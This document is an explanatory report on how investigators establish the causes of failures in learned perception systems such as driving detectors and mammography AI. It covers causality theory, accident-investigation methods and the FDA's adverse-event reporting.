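# Establishing the Cause of Failures in Learned Perception Systems

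## How learned perception systems work and who investigates when they fail

A learned perception system uses a trained neural network to detect, classify or measure things in sensor data. In a car, it turns camera images and laser scans into a description such as "pedestrian ahead, 20 metres, walking left". In a breast clinic, it assesses whether an X-ray shows signs of cancer. Mistakes by these systems sometimes hurt people. Investigators then have to establish the cause, as they would after a derailment or a bridge collapse, but they often find no broken part, for reasons that lie in how the systems work.

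### From camera image to brakes

A camera delivers a grid of numbers many times a second. A neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, turns each grid into a list of possible objects. Hu's *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* describes the steps for Faster R-CNN, a mainstream detector in 2020. The early layers reduce the image to maps of visual features. The next stage proposes boxes that might contain something, and a classifier gives each box a score for every kind of object in the training set. Ordinary code then deletes boxes that duplicate a better one and boxes whose scores fall below a threshold.

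If a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.34 and the threshold is 0.35, the system discards the detection and later stages never receive it. The score looks like a probability but may not behave like one. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, warns that a network's confidence values may be unrealistic. Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses a threshold of 0.35 for its main lidar detector (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and 0.2 for its camera detector, according to the *Perception component reference implementation design* in its manual. The designers had planned a high threshold for camera-only detections to limit false alarms, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one, so an investigator who read only the plan would misunderstand what the software does.

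Surviving boxes go to the tracker, which links detections over time into objects with a path and a speed. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* matches each new detection to an existing track, within limits on distance and size. It then updates the track with a Kalman filter, a standard formula for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. It can publish the result ten times a second. The default lifetime of a track is one second, in which a car at 25 mph covers about 11 metres.

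The tracker also combines detections from different sensors. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections from cameras, lidar and radar, and a setting for each stream determines whether it may start a new track. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures precise geometry, and radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. Prediction software then extends each track a few seconds into the future, a planner picks a path for the car, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

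That chain of separate modules is the classical design, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes an industry moving away from it. In 2024, Tesla replaced the whole chain, from camera input to the car's controls, with a single network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, uses a design between the two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large network that fuses the sensor data internally but still outputs a list of objects, and a separate layer that checks every path the system proposes. Waymo argues that engineers struggle to understand decisions in a pure end-to-end system. Waymo has a rival product to sell, but its point still matters to investigators because, without a list of objects, they have no direct way to check whether the system detected a pedestrian.

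### From scan to clinician

A diagnostic device has a shorter chain of steps, with a person at the end. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites. A relay computer in the clinic checked for new appointment lists, fetched the matching X-rays, replaced identifying details with codes and sent the images to the network. The network took the four standard views, returned a decision for the woman and for each breast, and marked suspicious regions. A threshold on the cancer score (the "operating point") determined who would be called back. The result was typically ready about 18 minutes after the scan, whereas the first human reading took about two days.

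In that trial the system ran silently and did not affect anyone's care. It is meant to replace the second of the two people who read each British mammogram, with a panel to settle disagreements. Other products show their output to the radiologist. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes one, Transpara, which first evens out image brightness between manufacturers, then runs one network module for calcium deposits and another for soft-tissue lesions. It scores each finding from 1 to 100 and marks those above 60 on the image, though the clinic can change that threshold. A clinician may act on a mark or dismiss it, so an error by the device usually affects the patient through the clinician's decision.

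### Training and the errors it leaves

Engineers train a perception network on examples labelled with the right answers, rather than writing down what a pedestrian or a tumour looks like. They run the network on these examples, measure how wrong its output is (the "loss"), and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce it. Hu points out that this procedure minimises the average loss over the whole collection. The trained network will still get some of its training examples wrong, and forcing it to get every one right risks overfitting, where it fits those examples closely but does worse on new ones. Correct output is even less guaranteed on inputs outside the training set.

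The network can miss a real object (a missed detection), report one that isn't there (a false detection), or find an object but give it the wrong class, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist, or the wrong position. The line between a position error and a miss is partly a convention. Evaluators commonly count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds 0.5. Position errors also occur in medical imaging. Kelly and colleagues looked at cancers that surfaced between screening rounds and that the AI had flagged on the earlier scan. The AI had picked the correct breast in 88% of them and the precise lesion in 58%.

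A persistent phantom object makes a car slow down unnecessarily, while a missed object can force it to brake violently later. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors on two public driving datasets by the speed lost or the braking and swerving required, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. Finding a perception error in a crash log is therefore not enough to establish what caused the crash. The type of error also doesn't show why the error occurred. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces missed detections to poor generalisation by the network, degraded input, or components that have fallen out of sync with each other.

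### Distribution shift

A network's measured accuracy holds for data like the data its developers tested it on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, sets out three standard forms, with x for the input and y for the right answer:

- Covariate shift: the inputs P(x) change, but the right answer for a given input, P(y|x), does not. Night replaces day.
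- Label shift: the mix of answers P(y) changes, but the appearance of each kind, P(x|y), does not. Cancer becomes more common among the women scanned.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) itself changes while the inputs stay the same, for instance because doctors redefine what counts as disease.

Xu trained five copies of the same detector on 40,000 road images each, varying only the share taken at night, and tested them all on night images. The copy trained only on daytime images scored 31.8% on mean average precision, a standard measure that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The score was 41.9% when 5,000 of the training images were taken at night, and 45.5% when half were. This is good evidence that missing night data lowered the average score, but much weaker evidence about why a detector missed any particular car at night, since the copy trained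 on half night images also missed many.

The medical example comes from Kelly and colleagues, who set the initial threshold for the London trial using historical scans, mostly from 2016. In the first weeks of the trial, which began in late 2023, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were one possible cause, since the recall rate in the older data was already 10.9% with the newer model and 6.3% with its predecessor from the same manufacturer. But the human readers had also grown more selective over those years, and the mix of cases varied from week to week. The researchers did not need to know how much each change had contributed to raise the threshold, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

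### Why there may be no broken part

A learned perception system can output the wrong answer even when its hardware works and its software runs exactly as its makers built it. Investigators may therefore find neither a broken part to compare with a sound one, as a metallurgist can with a cracked axle, nor a faulty line of code, such as one where a programmer wrote "less than" for "greater than".

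Some wrong answers are also expected. In the large retrospective part of Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI flagged 54% of the cancers that came to light within 39 months, and the first human reader flagged 44%. The AI therefore did better than the human reader on this demanding measure but still missed almost half of the cancers. One missed tumour does not show a malfunction, though a cluster of missed tumours on one machine might.

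A learned system's mistaken rule is not written in any line of code. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, tested automatic braking on three 2023 cars with a dummy crossing a dark track. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that a Honda and a Mazda did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, while a Subaru almost always stopped. With the dummy in white, the Honda shed 95% of its speed under modest street lighting but only 62% under brighter lighting. An engineer probably would not write such a rule on purpose. The institute tested the cars from outside and could not determine the cause, so the fault may lie in a network, a filter or the sensors. AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a summary of later tests by the American motoring club of that name, reports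 that night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, but that high-visibility clothing still had effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

An investigator first has to rule out conventional hardware and software faults. Hu lists missing data after a communication error or memory crash, a frozen input that repeats the same frame, and software that runs late. Any of these can look like a network's failure to recognise something.

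### Where a cause may lie

Going back along the chain gives a list of places to look.

- The scene: glare, an obstruction, an unusual object, clothing that hides a person's outline.
- The sensor: dirt, a hardware fault, or a mounting position that leaves a blind region.
- The network's computation: the input was good enough, and the score still came out too low or attached to the wrong class.
- The training data: too few examples of this kind of thing, or wrong labels on the ones there were.
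- The threshold or the tracker: the network did produce a detection, and later software discarded it or linked it to the wrong object.
- The planner: the list of objects was right and the car chose badly anyway.
- The human user or remote helper: a driver who should have been supervising, a radiologist who dismissed a correct mark, an operator watching a robotaxi from a control room.
- The organisation that set the requirements: it decided where the system may operate, what error rate to accept, and when to check for drift.

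A failure can have causes in several of these places at once, and the causes can be hard to separate. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI on scans from three makes of X-ray machine in Switzerland. With the threshold set at 23 out of 100 for every machine, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine, but only two on each of the others. It still missed eight when the threshold was lowered to 16, the best value for the Philips machine, so the threshold explains only part of the failure. The training data may explain the rest, because an executive of the AI's maker said that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. This is unconfirmed, as the company has published no detailed account of the training set. One could also blame whoever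 approved a single threshold for every machine, without ruling out either of these causes.

### Who investigates, and what for

The manufacturer usually investigates first, because it holds the logs and the software. It wants to prevent the failure from recurring, and may be able to do so without fully explaining it. Waymo, for example, describes a loop in which an automated "critic" flags bad driving, software gathers and labels the relevant data, and engineers retrain the models and validate them in simulation. The manufacturer also has an interest in which cause it finds.

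A safety board investigates to prevent future accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines a probable cause and issues recommendations but cannot order a recall. Because it looks for anything worth changing, it can examine every possible cause, from the sensor to the company's management. It often considers the human user early. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the board established that the driver had overridden the system, while the vehicle regulator pursued its own inquiry.

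That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has to decide whether a recall is needed. The Food and Drug Administration has the comparable role for medical devices. A regulator needs to know whether a safety defect exists across a population of products and whether the proposed remedy fixes it, and it can start with very little evidence. A file that NHTSA (2026) opened in October concerns an estimated 1,000 Tesla robotaxis that allegedly speed through active school zones. It rests on a petition with three video links and records no crashes. The speeding could come from a misread sign, an outdated map or the planner, but the cause hardly matters when NHTSA is deciding whether to look further.

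Establishing the cause matters more once there is a remedy to judge. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its robotaxis were passing stopped school buses, but reports of the same behaviour continued. According to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026), the regulator began asking in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. If the fix did not work, the company corrected either the wrong thing or only one of several causes.

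An expert witness in a lawsuit addresses the narrower question of liability, which is whether a specific defect or a specific person's carelessness caused a specific injury. Prevention and recalls are concerned with error rates across a fleet, so a retrained network that makes a third fewer errors counts as a success. The court needs to know whether that network would have braked for the pedestrian who was hit.

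## What an adequate statement of cause must show

Under the but-for test, something is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. An investigator applies this test by asking whether a different network would have braked for the pedestrian. Courts rely on the test, and many accident investigators use a version of it. It works well when only one thing went wrong. A learned perception system often fails because several conditions coincide, and the test may then yield either no cause or too many.

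### Where the but-for test fails

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a particular event, such as "the faulty brakes caused this accident". Halpern calls causation in a particular event actual causality. Under the but-for test, the simplest account of actual causality, A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A.

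In a well-known counterexample to the but-for test, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that her throw caused the bottle to break, but it fails the test because Billy's aim was just as good and his rock would have broken the bottle without hers.

The same thing can happen inside a car's software. Suppose a threshold discards a weak detection of a pedestrian, and the tracker would have dropped it anyway because it appeared in too few frames. Lowering the threshold alone would not have saved the detection, and neither would making only the tracker more lenient. An engineer who changes one setting at a time would wrongly conclude that neither setting matters.

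The but-for test can also count too many things as causes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates aviation, marine and rail accidents, gives an example in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). A driver comes to work ten minutes late, so the train leaves ten minutes late and hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but the bureau does not count the lateness as a cause because it did not make the journey more dangerous. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that every accident has an infinite set of but-for causes. An injured worker would have been unharmed if they had stayed at home that day, but nobody learns anything from knowing this.

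### Variables, equations and interventions

Halpern and Pearl proposed a more careful definition in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe an event with variables and structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Circumstances outside the model set the remaining variables. For a detector, one equation might give the score the network assigns to an image, and another might set detection to 1 if the score reaches the threshold and to 0 otherwise.

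An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Lowering the threshold therefore changes the detection without changing the score, while removing glare from the image changes the score and, through it, the detection.

Halpern and Pearl revised their definition once, and Halpern's 2015 version is simpler than either of the earlier two. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

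1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that changing X to x′ prevents φ while W stays frozen at the values w that it actually had. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where M is the model, u is the outside circumstances, ⊨ means "makes it true that" and ¬ means "not".
3. X contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

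When W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. Freezing some variables solves the bottle problem. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we may freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then stays intact, so her throw is a cause. No choice of frozen facts makes Billy's throw a cause.

Suppose a detection threshold filtered out a pedestrian that the tracker's rule would also have dropped. The tracker did not drop the pedestrian, because the detection never reached it. If we hold that fact fixed, a lower threshold lets the pedestrian through, so the threshold is a cause of the miss and the tracker's rule is not. This is a good account of what happened but a poor guide to repairs, because if only the threshold were lowered, the tracker would drop the pedestrian.

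Sometimes two causes act together and either would have been enough. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning also strikes. Under the 2015 definition, the match and the lightning are jointly the cause of the fire, and each is only part of that cause. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause by itself.

Whether something counts as a cause depends on the chosen variables. Halpern shows that adding a variable for how a forest fire came about can make the lightning a full cause instead of part of one, or stop the match from counting as a cause at all. Halpern also knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of cause is the right one, and settles for showing that it is useful. A finding of cause should therefore come with a list of the conditions the investigator considered. If the list omits training data, the investigator cannot identify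 it as a cause, however much testing they do.

### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

The gap between explaining a failure and repairing it is the subject of an October paper by Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. They simulate a car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. Each obstacle has a variable, set to 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is absent. The outcome O is 1 if the car fails in the same way as in the original run, which here means crashing into the same obstacle. They write u₁ for the original track with every obstacle present and u₀ for the empty track. Two definitions follow:

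- A sufficient explanation is a set S for which (M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1](O = 1), where no smaller part of S will do. Start with an empty track, put back only the obstacles in S, and the crash happens again.
- A necessary explanation is a set N for which (M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0](O = 0), where no smaller part of N will do. Start with the full track, take away only the obstacles in N, and that crash no longer happens.

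In their worked example the car hits obstacle 6.

| Obstacles on the track | Does the same crash happen? |
|---|---|
| All of them | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place alongside 5 and 6. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary explanation because removing both prevents the crash, although they cannot produce it by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, but only because obstacle 6 is the object the car hits.

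An engineer who wants to study the failure needs the sufficient set, and can vary the rest of the track to create more crashes of the same kind. Preventing the failure requires the necessary set. The car may still be no safer, because it could hit something else when O = 0, which only means that the original crash did not happen.

Finding these sets takes many simulations, because the number of combinations doubles with every obstacle. To save effort, the researchers first estimate each obstacle's "degree of responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 each get ½. The search then tries the obstacles with the highest estimates first.

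The method comes from a June paper by Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, which covered only sufficient explanations. They collected 32 simulated crashes, eight each on tracks with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. The explanations had a median of two obstacles on the simplest tracks and three on the most crowded. With 15 obstacles, an exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. The guided search found equally short explanations in 399 runs, including 200 to estimate responsibility. With six obstacles the estimates were not worthwhile, because the guided search took 237 runs and the exhaustive search took 64.

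The October evaluation was larger, with 100 crashes on each of 15 track layouts in two simulators. The researchers barred the search from removing the obstacle that the car had hit, which ruled out the trivial answer. Guided search for a necessary explanation took fewer runs than exhaustive search in every setting, but the savings varied widely. On one layout with 18 obstacles, it cut the number of runs from 300 to 66, while on another with 19 it cut them only from 340 to 324.

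Yaacov and colleagues also used the necessary explanations to alter each scene so that the car avoided the original crash. In the simpler simulator, both their method and random search always succeeded within 400 runs, but theirs usually changed the scene less. On one layout with 15 obstacles, their altered scenes were an average distance of 0.25 from the original, compared with 0.58 for random search and 0.38 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of the system's behaviour. In the harder simulator, no method always succeeded, but theirs succeeded most often.

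These experiments show that the definitions can work on a neural network without access to its internals. They don't show why the network steered badly, because the only candidate causes were obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues also acknowledge that they use a simplified definition of a sufficient explanation, which tests a set of obstacles against only one background. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, but adding another obstacle might steer the car away from the crash.

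### An invented case: a pedestrian at dusk

In an invented case with simple numbers, a car drives towards a low sun at dusk. Its network gives a person on the road a score of 0.34, below the threshold of 0.50, so the software discards the detection. Investigators then try three changes, one at a time.

| Change | Score | Threshold | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.50 | No |
| Lower the threshold to 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Yes |
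| Remove the glare from the image | 0.62 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Add 400 dusk images to the training data | 0.55 | 0.50 | Yes |

Each change would have produced a detection, so the high threshold, the glare and the lack of dusk images all pass the but-for test. The test does not rank them, so the manufacturer and a lawyer for the injured person can truthfully name different causes, such as the glare and the threshold.

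Actual causality doesn't single out one cause either. Halpern proves that anything that passes the but-for test also counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition. Each of the three conditions (the high threshold, the glare and the shortage of dusk images) is a necessary explanation of the miss by itself, with a responsibility of 1. The sufficient explanation contains all three, assuming that changing more than one of them never brings the miss back.

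The scores also do not identify a main cause. Removing the glare raises the score most, but the investigators chose how large to make each change. A threshold of 0.35 would still have missed the person, and so might a network trained on 100 extra images instead of 400. An investigator who tried only those smaller changes might have concluded that neither the threshold nor the training data was a cause.

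Further facts could distinguish the three. A threshold of 0.30 might make the car brake constantly for shadows. The 400 images might have helped only because retraining shifts many scores slightly, in which case 400 daytime images would have worked as well. The car's written specification might have required a threshold of 0.30. Halpern discusses an extension of the theory that considers what is normal, under which a departure from the specification would stand out as a cause. But the specification is a human decision, which investigators cannot infer from the physics of the event.

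### The dispute over "root cause"

Investigators who find several causes often call one the root cause and stop there because they expect that correcting it will prevent a recurrence. Some prominent safety researchers object that investigators choose this stopping point but present it as a discovery.

The course notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2016) warn against "root cause seduction", in which belief in a root cause gives people an illusion of control. They usually settle on an operator's error or a technical failure, fix the symptom, and have the same accident again. CAST is an accident analysis method associated with Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Her *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) adds that most of the older safety tools rest on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete for systems that rely heavily on computers.

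Dekker (2017), in a guide to investigating human error, rejects the idea of a primary cause. On this view, an accident needs many factors, each necessary but sufficient only together, as in the dusk case. In the chapter *Cause is Something You Construct*, Dekker writes that people still feel pressure to name a cause because not knowing frightens them, or because they want to start on countermeasures or want someone to punish.

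Erik Hollnagel, another critic, doubts that accidents are repeatable. The British Safety Council's *Looking for the root cause* presents his argument that rewinding and replaying events would rarely produce the same result every time. This objection is stronger for traffic or a hospital ward than for a perception network, because a stored network will normally give a stored image the same score on every run.

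Defenders of root causes reply that prevention needs a stopping rule, because an investigation could otherwise go as far back as the invention of the car. Arnold, in *Seeking the Root Cause of Safety Lapses Requires Asking the Right Questions*, cites the American workplace safety regulator, which defines a root cause as an underlying reason that identifies at least one correctable failure in the system. Hopkins similarly argues for concentrating on but-for causes that someone can control, and complains that Leveson and Dekker caricature earlier work that never assumed a single cause.

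*Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) gives the most careful definition of a root cause. It defines one as a necessary causal factor with no further cause behind it once the analyst has applied a stopping rule, which must be explicit and reasoned. The ATSB has such a rule, under which investigators continue, within their budget, as long as they are finding significant problems that an organisation could practicably address.

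Ladkin's definition satisfies much of what the critics want, since it treats the stopping point of a causal analysis as a choice that requires reasons. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who chooses. A manufacturer that routinely retrains its networks may be inclined to stop at "too few dusk images", because it already has a way to fix that, and may never examine its own decision to let the car drive at dusk.

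### Two working tests from accident investigation

The ATSB avoids the word "cause" and looks for contributing factors. Its *Investigation report terminology* says a contributing factor must be an event or condition that increases risk. Without that factor, the accident would probably not have happened, the harm would probably have been avoided or less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more.

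Investigators test whether a proposed factor existed and whether it influenced the problem. To test its influence, they check whether the factor came at the right time, whether it was strong enough, whether the problem shrank when the factor went away, and whether anything else could explain the problem. They must record the evidence both for and against the factor.

The third way to qualify lets investigators trace causes back one link at a time. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the threshold caused a miss, a 70% chance that a hurried review led to that threshold, and a 70% chance that understaffing led to the hurried review. If the links are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 34%. The ATSB would still count understaffing as a contributing factor, but a civil court that required a better than even chance of a connection to the injury would reject it. The ATSB accepts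 this because it wants to find problems it would otherwise overlook, and it warns readers not to treat its findings as legal causes.

At the inquest into a 2005 aircraft accident in Queensland, lawyers for Australia's aviation regulator alleged that the approach was biased towards blaming organisations. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the coroner found no such bias in the method but questioned the use of a 66% standard for human behaviour.

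In the dusk case, the glare, the threshold and the missing images could all be contributing factors. The ATSB does not rank such factors by how much they contributed, but it singles out "safety issues", which belong to an organisation or system and could cause harm again. The threshold and the training data would qualify, but the glare on one evening would not. This distinction narrows the search for a remedy, and the glare can still count as a contributing factor.

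Ladkin and colleagues developed a stricter method, Why-Because Analysis. The analyst lists the relevant facts, identifies the event that did the harm, and works backwards from it, building a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Every arrow from a cause A to an effect B must pass a Counterfactual Test, in which the analyst asks whether B would still have occurred if A had not occurred and everything else had stayed the same. If the answer is "yes" or even "it could have", A is not a necessary causal factor. Sanders, in *Why-Because Analysis*, describes a second check, the Causal Sufficiency Test, in which the analyst asks whether the listed causes together make the effect inevitable. If they don't, the graph is missing at least one cause.

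*An Example of Why-Because Analysis* examines the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993. The plane landed fast in a thunderstorm, and the pilots could not activate any of its braking systems for nine seconds. It ran off the runway and over an earth bank, and two people died. The onboard computer had delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust because the gentle touchdown had not compressed the left landing gear enough. The list of causes classifies this delay as a matter of design. It also includes water on the runway and a wind shear warning that led the crew to fly 20 knots faster. The earth bank is also a cause, because the first officer would almost certainly have survived without it. The analysis can thus explain a crash in which the equipment worked as designed, and failures of learned perception systems usually present the same difficulty.

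Writing out every causal link can also expose gaps. In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer found that the official statement of probable cause for a 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago left out something that was in the body of the report.

The two methods can give different results when the suspected cause is missing training data. Training usually involves random choices, so ten networks trained with the same 400 extra images would give the pedestrian somewhat different scores. If eight detected the pedestrian and two did not, the lack of those images would meet the ATSB's standard. It would not count as a cause under Why-Because Analysis, because the miss could have happened even with the images. The ATSB's standard seems more practical for networks, since retraining rarely guarantees a particular result, provided investigators report how many networks they trained.

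### Does a single error have a cause beyond the error rate?

A patient might ask why the mammography system in the London study missed their cancer. There may be no answer beyond the fact that the system misses many cancers.

On one view, the cause to establish is whatever sets a network's error rate, rather than a separate cause for each error. Ladkin distinguishes accident investigation from quality control, in which engineers might ask why only 80% of the items from a production line pass inspection. They want to raise the percentage and have little reason to write a history of each bad item. A network's errors can be similar, since retraining might just replace them with a different set. An explanation of one missed tumour may come down to a quirk of a few pixels that is no help in predicting errors on the next patient. A network can also make an error without anything having happened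 to it just beforehand. Ladkin notes that the standard engineering definition of failure, a loss of the ability to perform as required, does not fit software, which loses no ability when it gives a wrong result.

The opposite answer is that every error has its own cause, and the error rate only counts these errors. Elimelech and colleagues argue that causal models built from statistics suit prediction but are the wrong tool for explaining one specific and possibly rare failure. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the particular image, weights and threshold together produced the wrong output, and a suitable change to any of them would have corrected it.

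A failure has a cause, but knowing it may be of little use. A cause becomes useful when it identifies a group of cases with a higher error rate, such as the patients scanned on the Philips machine in the Swiss mammography study. A patient scanned on that machine can judge the chance of an error better than the overall rate alone would allow.

Failure rates can also give a rough probability that a factor caused a particular failure. Suppose the car in the dusk example misses 6% of pedestrians in glare and 2% in otherwise identical scenes without it. About two of every six misses in glare would have happened anyway, so for any one of them there is about a 67% chance that the car would have detected the pedestrian without glare. This calculation assumes that glare never helps the network detect a pedestrian it would otherwise miss. If the original image still exists, removing the glare and rerunning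 the network on it would give better evidence.

The decision that a system with that error rate was good enough to use can also be a contributing factor in every injury that follows, even when nobody can explain the individual errors.

### Five requirements for a statement of cause

An adequate statement of cause must do more than pass the but-for test. The same five requirements apply whether the evidence comes from adverse-event reports, a forensic investigation, a replay of the incident, the training data or the network's internals.

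1. Someone tested the cause by changing it, and the failure went away. In the dusk case, this means running the same image through the same network without the glare and recording exactly what changed. A general tendency to miss people at dusk is a reason to run the test and cannot replace it.
2. The investigators excluded rival explanations. They trained another network with 400 extra daytime images, for example, to check that the dusk images made the difference. They also looked for a second condition, such as a strict tracker, that would have produced the same failure anyway.
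3. The cause covers similar cases. Other people standing in front of a low sun also receive low scores, and their scores also rise without the glare. A court deciding about one injury may be able to do without this, but a regulator considering a recall cannot.
4. The cause points to a remedy that someone can carry out, with known side effects. A lower threshold does not qualify until someone has counted the false alarms it would create.
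5. Other people can repeat the test. They need the original sensor data, the exact version of the network, and the thresholds and other settings in force at the time. If only the manufacturer has these, outsiders have to take its word for the cause.

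## What device adverse-event reports reveal about cause

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in which a medical device may have played a part, according to its *MDR Data Files* page. The agency publishes the reports after removing trade secrets and personal details, so researchers and journalists often turn to them when an AI device comes under suspicion. The reports can show that something may be wrong, but they seldom include a test of what caused it, partly because the law requires a report long before anyone knows the cause.

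### Who must report, and when

The duty to report device adverse events comes from a federal regulation, 21 CFR Part 803. The search page of the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, which holds the reports, summarises who must report to whom.

| Who | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | FDA | FDA | FDA |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer |
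| Hospital, clinic or nursing home | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | No duty |
| Individual clinician or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

A company or hospital must report an event once it has information that reasonably suggests a device "may have caused or contributed to" harm, even if nobody has established the cause. A manufacturer must also report a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform as intended, if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that faulty design, poor labelling and user error can all be factors in a reportable event.

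A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report an event after learning of it, or five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, so the company that made the device usually writes the account.

Many of these reports are late or incomplete. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a study of about 4.4 million initial reports on devices of all kinds. Manufacturers met the 30-day limit for 71% of the reports, and another 15.5% had missing or invalid data. Some companies also file summary reports that cover several events at once. Kenner (2026) reports in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that the FDA announced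 an end to one such programme in 2019 but continued the practice through unpublished exemptions. Kenner also describes a study in which 57% of summary reports listed no device or use problem. Another 11% were wrongly labelled as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a shared platform for reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and food, and said it would replace MAUDE, the existing database of device reports, in May. It is unclear whether that happened on time. MedDeviceGuide, a trade site, wrote in early June that all the old device data had moved. But in late July the FDA still described the move on its download page as due in 2026, and the MAUDE search page was still running. The FDA expects AEMS to bring standardised reporting and better analysis tools. These may make patterns easier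 to find, but they won't supply the tests of cause that some reports lack.

### How manufacturers code a cause

Each report contains a written narrative and a set of codes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains a common set so that regulators in different countries can compare reports, and the FDA's electronic system accepts it, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA's eMDR System*. An IMDRF guide (2026) explains how to choose the codes. Four groups of codes describe the event: what went wrong with the device (A), which component was involved (G), the patient's symptoms (E) and the consequences for the patient (F). The other three describe the manufacturer's investigation.

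- B codes give the method. B01 means that someone tested the device itself, B24 that someone reviewed its event log, and B17 that the manufacturer never got the device back.
- C codes give the findings, such as a leaking seal (C0703) or "Device Problem Excluded" (C1902).
- D codes give the root cause that the manufacturer settled on, such as manufacturing (D03) or a user's failure to follow instructions (D1101).

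IMDRF expects at least one code from every group, but some codes mean "not known". A manufacturer that knows only the name of the device can therefore file a correctly coded first report. It must replace any codes that mean the investigation is unfinished before filing the final report.

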